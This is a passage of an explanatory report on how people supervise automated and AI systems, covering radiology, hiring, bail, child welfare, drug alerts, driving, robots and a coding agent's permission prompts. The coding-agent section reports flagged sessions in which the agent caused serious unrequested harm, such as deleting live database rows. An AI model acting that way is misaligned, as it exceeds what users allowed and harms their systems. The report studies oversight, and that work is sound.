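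In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans from 20 cases for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, both with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of ratings, down from 63.3% without AI. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage rests on only 30 ratings, but together with the mammography results they suggest that experience at least partly protects people from being misled by AI errors.

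These errors are false alarms and wrong categories, which a reader can see and question. A missing flag can also mislead people. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers found was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers probably took the missing mark as a sign that nothing was there. The study was small and included far more AI errors than a clinic would see. Still, it raises a problem for any arrangement in which a person mainly reviews what the machine flags, because a catch rate measured on flagged cases leaves out the cases the machine missed.

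People also follow wrong advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing an AI adviser with a senior colleague would not, by itself, make a junior doctor more critical of the advice.

AI can still improve screening overall. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). But a good system can help radiologists on the many cases it gets right and still mislead them on the few it gets wrong.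 A hospital that measures only the overall benefit will not see how its radiologists respond to the system's errors.

### Recruiters and a discriminatory adviser

Supervisors sometimes do the opposite and ignore the machine. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, one purpose of the AI Act's oversight duty, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues). The study recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

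The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well. The researchers randomly drew the professionals from panels and split them into three groups. One group chose alone, one saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and one saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the two groups with AI which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

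Participants chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two points apart. Random choice would give 50%. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, so the warning did not make them more selective. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice, and contrast it with automation bias.

The grades had only a weak influence, but it was enough to change who got chosen. Professionals who worked alone favoured women. With the fair AI, the discrimination against men disappeared. With the generic AI, professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Participants' own preferences affected their choices by about the same amount in all three conditions. They often overrode the AI, but their overrides were unrelated to its bias. A supervisor can therefore reject a large share of a system's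 recommendations and still pass on its bias, and counting overrides would not reveal this.

The payment scheme may explain part of the result, because it gave participants a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (91% against 85% in the hiring task, though without a separate test set), and following either would have earned most participants more than their own choices did. This made the experiment a harsh test of oversight, but probably a realistic one. In later interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and wanted to learn whether their decisions had turned out well.

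In its summary of the experiment, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) says that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for oversight in which one person reviews one recommendation at a time. It also shows a benefit from the systemic layer, since removing gender from the AI's inputs reduced gender bias before any human review, though it did not remove bias by nationality.

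### When people and AI do better together

The radiologists followed wrong advice too often, while the recruiters ignored useful advice. To find out which effect dominates, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of the evidence is about people who could override the AI.

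The differences here are in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), which makes results from different tasks comparable. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). By the experimenters' measures, an organisation would on average have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

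The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the combination 90%.

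Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI was wrong on 27. If people corrected ten of those mistakes but finished with only 69 right answers, they must also have changed 14 of the AI's 73 right answers to wrong ones. For the birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes to reach 90 right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

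This result adds to Bainbridge's point about companies that install a computer because it outperforms the operator and then ask the operator to check it. When the computer was better than the operator, overrides tended to make things worse.

However, the meta-analysis has limits that weaken the case for dropping the human. It compares average performance, which can hide the value of a supervisor who stops a rare disaster. Vaccaro and colleagues say their findings apply only to the tasks researchers chose to study, and the results varied so much between experiments that the average is a weak guide to any one of them.

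Results for newer AI systems are broadly similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier study for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. This loss is larger than in the earlier study, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it is not good evidence that supervision has got worse. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some entries are probably wrong. The agreement with the earlier study, which people did by hand, is some reassurance.

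A medical trial in Sánchez's review is an example of such a loss. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. Those with the model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The researchers did not measure why the doctors failed to benefit, but suggested that they asked the model poor questions, held on to their first diagnosis and dismissed correct suggestions. Newer models are far stronger than GPT-4, which may widen the gap between the model and the doctors supervising it.

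### Drivers and people near robots

A driver who supervises a car may have a few seconds to make a decision, while a recruiter can take a minute, though the driver can see the danger through the windscreen. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a partly automated car drive straight into an object on the road.

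In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo had drivers spend about 30 minutes on a test track in a car that steered and braked very reliably. Then the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not react. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object. Instructions had explained the system's limits and the drivers' own responsibility, and reminders kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. The drivers who crashed were looking at the object when they hit it.

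In the chain of six steps, the problem was visible and the drivers saw it, but they did not understand that the car would not deal with it. This result is difficult for companies that monitor a supervisor's gaze, because an eye-tracking camera would have rated these drivers as attentive. A test track differs from a public road, and some drivers may have assumed that Volvo would not let them crash. But a driver who trusts the manufacturer that much would be in the same danger on a motorway.

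When the car does prompt them to take over, drivers respond fairly fast. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies of how long people take to resume control, most of them in simulators. The average was about 2.7 seconds, though the averages of single experiments ranged from under one second to almost twenty. People were slower when they held a phone or another device, and faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already had a takeover in the same experiment. A study with many takeovers per person will therefore underestimate how long drivers take in a first emergency on the road, when they have had no practice. At 110 km/h a car travels more than 80 metres in 2.7 seconds, and by then the driver has only begun to take control. Hickert and colleagues assume that a person needs 5 to 8 seconds to take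 control safely, which is more cautious and seems better suited to planning.

Takeover times would have told Volvo nothing about the 21 drivers, whose car never made a request.

People also defer to robots they have just seen fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 participants, one at a time, to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in. In small follow-up experiments, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered.

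The experiment had only 26 participants, and the setting gave them reasons to comply. Someone who meets a robot in a smoke-filled corridor may well assume that the building's managers put it there for emergencies. A warehouse worker who works with a robot every day would know its faults better. The experiment still undermines a common assumption in safety plans, that people will stop trusting a machine once they have seen it go wrong.

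A person who supervises several robots has to choose which one to watch. If they look at ten video feeds in turn for three seconds each, and each dangerous movement by a robot is visible for six seconds, they will catch only 30% of these movements, even if they recognise trouble instantly. With four feeds they would catch 75%, and with two they would catch all of them. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company can't apply a catch rate from an experiment with one robot to a fleet. The experiment has to use as many robots as the real supervisor will have, and the robots should go wrong without raising an alarm.

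### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy for automation bias is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two related designs with 199 people, who chose substitutes for ingredients in meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide first and could then change their minds, some had to wait before the advice appeared, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made people follow wrong advice less often than when the AI simply gave its answer with an explanation.

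People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking. Choosing ingredients is also a low-stakes task, so the effect on radiologists or developers may differ. Judging first also takes time. A developer who had to write down a judgement before each of 100 permission prompts a day, at 20 seconds each, would spend 33 minutes a day on it. Few would put up with that, and many would write anything to get past the prompt. Judging first makes more sense for a few important decisions than for many routine ones.

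Designers more often add an explanation or a confidence score to the AI's output. Both are easy to add, but the evidence for them is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Their 2026 update links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but the comparison is exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from those without in other ways. Sánchez shares Green's concern that explanations can raise trust in wrong advice, and adds that many are only approximations that software produces after the prediction. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing confidence levels, teaching users how the system reaches its conclusions and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment tested none of these.

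Training also has a mixed record. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half then received language-model suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the doctors who received unaltered suggestions. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial could not measure whether it helped, but the training did not fully protect them from being misled by the errors.

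Long experience in the job itself looks more protective, as the mammography and aneurysm studies found, but an organisation can't produce it quickly. It can escalate doubtful cases to its most experienced people, but the number has to stay small, or the senior staff will end up reviewing them hastily too.

Dividing the work may be more promising than having a person check all of it. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and their average gain (0.22) was not statistically significant. The 2026 update again finds that dividing the work is associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. This is a correlation, so controlled experiments would have to show that the division causes the gain and that the gain lasts when the AI improves at the human's part.

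Auto mode divides the work in this way, with the classifier handling routine approvals and the person getting a question when it blocks something that the agent can't work around. That spares people the task the 1,053 testers did badly, but it gives them less practice for the cases that do reach them. Sánchez reports on four Polish endoscopy centres where doctors began to use AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the change and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the fall is an early warning of lost skill and not proof of it. Bainbridge recommended regular practice by hand to counter that risk, and an organisation that adopts an automatic check would have to set aside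 working time for it.

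## Records of supervisors at work

Experiments only partly show how supervisors behave on ordinary days, because participants know that someone is studying them and their mistakes seldom hurt anyone. Records of real work avoid both problems, but at work nobody knows in advance which advice a supervisor should reject, as researchers do when they plant wrong answers in an experiment. Supervisors also choose which cases to override. If doctors overrule a treatment program mostly for their sickest patients, those patients will do worse than the rest, however good the doctors' decisions were.

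To separate the effect of an override from the reasons for it, researchers look for something the supervisors did not choose, such as a duty rota or a software fault.

### Bail judges and a duty rota

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. Many courts give the judge an algorithm's risk score and its recommendation to release or detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. The judges' narrow legal task is to release most people while preventing missed court dates and new arrests before trial, either of which the study counts as misconduct.

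If a judge detains someone, nobody learns what that person would have done at home. A judge who detains many people may also be stricter than the algorithm's designers without being any worse at predicting misconduct. The court's rota helps with the missing outcomes. Judges take turns on shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, it is nearly a matter of chance who gets which judge. The method works like this, with invented numbers:

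1. Take a judge who releases 80% of defendants, and imagine that the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Both release the same share, so strictness can't explain a difference between them.
2. The judge detained some people in the algorithm's 80%, so their behaviour is unknown. But other judges received similar people by chance and released many of them.
3. Within the algorithm's 80%, compare the judges. Suppose that those who release 80% of this group see misconduct in 12% of the people they release, and those who release 90% see it in 13%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 14%, an estimate for the whole group, including the people whom some judges detained.
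4. If 16% of the people our judge released commit misconduct, the judge did worse than the algorithm would have done.

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this estimate is less certain (its standard error is 14 points). Among the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% of all defendants if everyone had been released. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the rate of misconduct but raised the number of cases from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

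Without the rota, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, because of the missing outcomes. Even with the rota, the method depends on extending a line beyond the data. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

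The result hardly changed when Angelova and colleagues counted only new violent arrests, or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. This matters because some judges care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, so the study's main measure may not reflect their priorities. Results were also similar for defendants of different ages and races.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for similar kinds of defendants, so an organisation could not have identified them from override rates. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another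 defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but years of experience made no detectable difference.

Judges who did worse than the algorithm in the first half of the period tended to do worse in the second half too. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would still struggle to identify them, because the estimates, based on an average of about 600 cases per judge, were too noisy to grade individuals reliably.

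### Overrides that serve another goal

Bail law gives judges one goal, so a worse prediction means a worse decision. In sentencing, a judge may have several goals and may override the algorithm's prediction deliberately to serve one of them.

Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences so that its courts could keep the 25% with the lowest risk out of prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the score's cut-off with people just above it. The two groups were nearly alike, but only those below the cut-off were recommended for leniency. That group was 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for a lighter punishment received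 one.

Judges often departed from the score for young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so they score high, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If the judges had always followed the recommendations, young defendants' chance of prison or jail would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4. Counting these overrides as errors makes sense only if the organisation also wants to imprison more young people. In the final version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) find that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young. The judges' use of the score did not detectably reduce reoffending.

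Fear of blame can also affect overrides. In 2011, Kentucky made release without money bail the default for defendants with a low or moderate risk score. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median judge overruled this default about two thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases, and others almost never did. Kentucky elects its judges, and voters are more likely to notice a released defendant who commits a crime than a harmless one who stays in jail.

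*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses the same reform to test whether blame matters. Judges already had the risk levels before the reform, but no recommendations came with them. If a recommendation matters only because it is informative, adding one should have changed nothing. Albright compared cases on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the reform, because only those below the line gained a recommendation of leniency. Among cases near the line, decisions without money bail rose by 30–40%. This estimate accounts for some judges having ignored the risk levels until the law required them to consider them.

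Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if things go wrong. She did not observe blame directly, but other evidence is consistent with her explanation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little. A supervisor's override rate may therefore change because of who will take the blame, even if the supervisor's skill stays the same.

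The Kentucky reform had a much smaller effect on the number of people in jail. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. Albright counted decisions to set no money bail, but defendants who would have paid bail leave jail either way. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendations than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who dealt with more Black defendants responded less.

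### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

The best evidence that overrides can work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault gave some families the wrong risk score. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the children would later enter care or be the subject of another call. If the score for entering care was 18 or higher, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

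A fault in a child welfare screening program made some database queries return zeros, so the program could treat a family with a long record as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared cases for which staff had seen the same score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% to investigation when the true score was higher, and around 30% of the others. If staff had followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same.

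Among cases that should have carried the highest risk label, staff sent about the same share to investigation whatever score they saw. The share did not fall even when the program understated the risk of entering care by more than 12 points.

Staff heard the call itself, while the score used only administrative records. They could also open those records and read the correct history of a family whose score was based on false zeros. They had done the job before the score existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the open question of whether new staff who learn the job with a score on the screen would do less well.

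The results might also arise if staff largely made up their own minds and paid little attention to the score, without recognising any particular number as wrong. But they did not ignore it entirely, since the share of highest-risk cases they sent to investigation rose from 58% to 71% after the tool arrived. The recalculated score can also be wrong about a family, but the decisions of the social workers who visited the families provide a partial check. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the social workers opened a case for services for more than half of those whose risk the program had understated and for 15% of the others.

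Staff were worse at catching errors in the other direction, when a case was wrongly labelled high-risk. They sent 66% of all cases labelled high-risk to investigation, and 57% of those where the label was wrong. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to close these cases, which may have discouraged them from doing so, and screeners probably fear closing a case that later ends in harm more than any other mistake. Needless investigations also burden families.

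The fault went unnoticed for some time, even while staff were correcting its effects case by case. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have spotted it if the screen had shown the inputs behind each score, but that this might instead have persuaded them not to check the original records. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, real-time oversight worked fairly well here, but it did not alert the people responsible for systemic oversight.

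These results are compatible with the study of bail judges. The screeners were correcting a program that had lost some of its data, and they could see that data. The judges were trying to predict better than a program that worked as designed, usually from a written report read before a hearing of less than five minutes. An organisation that wants overrides to work should therefore ask what information its supervisors have that the machine lacks, and whether they have time to examine it.

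### Doctors who dismiss warnings

Prescribing software checks a doctor's orders and warns the doctor if a drug may interact badly with another or if the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can then cancel the order or override the alert. A careless override removes a safeguard, much as careless approval of a permission prompt does.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. In 37.7% of cases, nobody recorded a reason. On the wards, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered, so reading each one carefully would have taken up much of a doctor's time.

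This override rate may be less alarming than it looks, because many alerts don't matter. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts against patients' medical records and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The study chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share is probably higher for alerts in general. If 7.3% of 1,000 alerts were relevant, a perfect doctor would override 927 and act on 73. A doctor who overrode 950 would miss at least 23 of the relevant ones, and could miss all 73. A doctor may therefore be dangerous even with an override rate only about two percentage points above the perfect doctor's.

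Someone therefore has to examine the overrides themselves. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* did this for drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts over three years. The researchers sampled 496 overrides and found 338 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of conditions such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin.

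The sample was eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the 68.2% may not hold for all 14,900 or so overrides. These prescribers may be more careless than their colleagues, or their patients may set off more pointless alerts. The reviewers also judged only overrides, so they could not find cases where a doctor wrongly obeyed an alert, which can deprive a patient of a useful drug.

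Staff at the Harvard practices accepted 40% of alerts, while staff at the Saudi hospitals accepted about 5%. The Harvard practices had already filtered out many unimportant warnings, which may help explain the difference. But the two places differed in many other ways, including the kinds of alert they counted, so the comparison doesn't prove that filtering works.

### Developers and their standing permissions

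In Anthropic's 2026 records of Claude Code, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the program wrote before starting work. A plan sets the direction of the work, and developers usually have a view on that. Permission prompts interrupt them to approve single commands, most of which are harmless.

The 97% approval rate isn't by itself evidence that users are careless. If 1% of prompts asked for something dangerous, a perfect user would approve 99% of them. The 3% that real users reject could include every dangerous request or none of them. The main evidence of carelessness is the experiment in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

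The 97% also leaves out actions for which users no longer see a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% who let the agent run interpreters such as Python. Allowing interpreters is almost as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

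Many users were therefore no longer in the loop, even though the product kept them there by default. Some may still have been on the loop, watching and able to step in, since Anthropic found earlier that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. The records of standing permissions don't show how many were still watching.

Some developers supervise more closely when the stakes are higher. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each action by hand. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built his own filter that approved the routine 90% of actions and escalated the sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic chose these customers to promote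 its product, so they may not be typical.

Their habits affect how to read Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm here means harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. If many developers do what the Gusto engineer does, manual sessions contain more of the work in which such harm is possible, and they would look worse even if both modes were equally safe. Other differences could make manual approval look better. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, which may give each auto session more opportunities to go wrong.

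Comparing only flagged sessions adds another problem, because the safety systems may flag one mode more readily than the other. Only the two percentages in the table come from Anthropic.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

With these numbers, auto mode would have the lower rate among flagged sessions but more harmful sessions in total. If the systems flagged manual sessions more often, auto mode's true advantage would be larger than it appears. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and those users may differ from the rest.

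Anthropic could learn more from its change of default, because auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Researchers could compare how harm changed on the plans that switched and on those that did not, as Albright did with Kentucky's reform. They would need to count every account on a plan, whichever mode its user chose, and grade a random sample of sessions instead of the flagged ones. Assigning the default at random would be better, because individual and business customers may follow different trends.

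### Counting interventions on robots

The rate of human intervention for robots means little without a definition of "intervention". Suppose a warehouse's robots pick 10,000 items in a day. They ask remote staff for help 200 times, and a worker walks over to clear a jam 30 times. Supervisors step in 15 times to correct a robot that has not asked for help, and they press the emergency stop 5 times.

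| What counts as an intervention | Interventions | Picks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stops only | 5 | 99.95% |
| Everything except answers to the robots' requests | 50 | 99.5% |
| Everything | 250 | 97.5% |

A company could truthfully advertise any of the three percentages, but a customer who has to employ the remote staff needs the last one. A safety assessor should look at the 15 corrections and 5 emergency stops, because only those are overrides. Helping a jammed robot isn't an override, since the robot has already stopped working. Robotaxi companies have refused to publish how often their cars ask for help, so outsiders can't separate overrides from requests for help in those fleets.

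The rate at which robots need help also depends on the unit used. A robot that needs help once an hour has a lower rate per item if it works faster, and a delivery robot has a lower rate per kilometre on long, empty pavements than on short, crowded ones. Two companies' rates are comparable only if their robots do similar work in similar places.

A falling intervention rate can mean that the robots have improved or that the supervisors have stopped paying attention. To tell which, the warehouse also has to count the errors that nobody stopped. If customers later report 100 damaged or wrong items, and each of the 20 overrides prevented another, the supervisors caught 20 of 120 errors, or 17%. If overrides fall to 10 while complaints stay at 100, supervision has probably got worse, even though the company could report the drop as an improvement in its robots.

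Records of an override also can't show what would have happened without it, just as records of a detention can't show what the defendant would have done if released. Engineers can partly recover this by replaying the recorded sensor data in a simulator and letting the robot continue without the override. The result depends on how well the simulator predicts how people nearby would have moved in response to the robot.

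A warehouse could also assign supervisors to robots at random and compare them, as the court's rota made possible for judges. But 600 cases per judge were too few to rate individual judges, even though misconduct occurred in about one in six cases where they granted release. If a supervisor's robots make a dangerous movement once in 10,000 picks, it would take years of records to tell whether the supervisor is good at the job.

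## Accident investigations and official inquiries

Accident investigations, unlike records of ordinary work, start from a single dangerous moment. Investigators reconstruct it, sometimes to a fraction of a second, so they can find the step at which an override or escalation failed.

### The test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car's safety driver was unhurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the driver. The timeline here follows the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

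| Seconds before impact | Car's computer | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches the label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
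| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The driver's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The driver told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no activity.

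The override failed because the driver didn't see the problem in time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

The car also failed to escalate. Its computer had been tracking something in the road for more than four seconds before it classed the situation as an emergency. Each time it reclassified the object, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it couldn't predict the woman's path. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers to expect this.

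Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her until it had passed. An earlier alert might have worked, but an alert 1.2 seconds before the impact would have come too late if she had responded as slowly as she did about 19 minutes before the crash. That time, she took the wheel three seconds after the car warned her that its automation was switching off, which is close to the average in the takeover experiments.

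The car could have braked without the operator. Uber limited automatic braking to about three quarters of the force that the tyres and road allowed, and if that wasn't enough to avoid a crash, the car did not brake hard. Braking with all the available force from the moment the computer recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 20 mph, assuming the car could have reached that force at once.

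Uber also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between competing commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, with its braking system on and ideal sensors, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variants and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, re-created the crash on a closed course and found that a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

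Every test car recorded its driver on video, but Uber's supervisors said they rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone ban, and dismissed nine of them. It usually checked video only after someone had reported a possible offence, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had ever checked this driver's. She had completed the route 73 times and received a performance reward. On the night of the crash she was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, so a few minutes of video from a similar trip would have been enough to catch her.

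About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second person in the passenger seat to note unusual events. A new tablet made the note-taking easier, and having one person per car let the company run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the driver more to do and removed someone who could have spotted a hazard or reminded her of her duties.

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Uber employed 254 test drivers in Tempe alone and had to expect that some would stop watching the road, whatever the reason. In this case the reason was arguably misconduct rather than complacency, since the driver was watching television and the NTSB describes one 26-second look at the console as deliberate.

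Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend the company's permission to test. When Uber restarted in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it put a second person back in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and dropped the one-second pause. Less changed outside the company. The NTSB criticised Arizona for still having no safety-focused approval process for such tests, and asked the federal road-safety regulator to require companies to submit safety self-assessments, which were voluntary.

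### The San Francisco blackout

The car in Tempe never sent a request for help with the woman in the road, whereas Waymo's cars in San Francisco sent more requests than remote staff could answer during a power cut on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to about 30% of the city, and many traffic lights were dark. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go.

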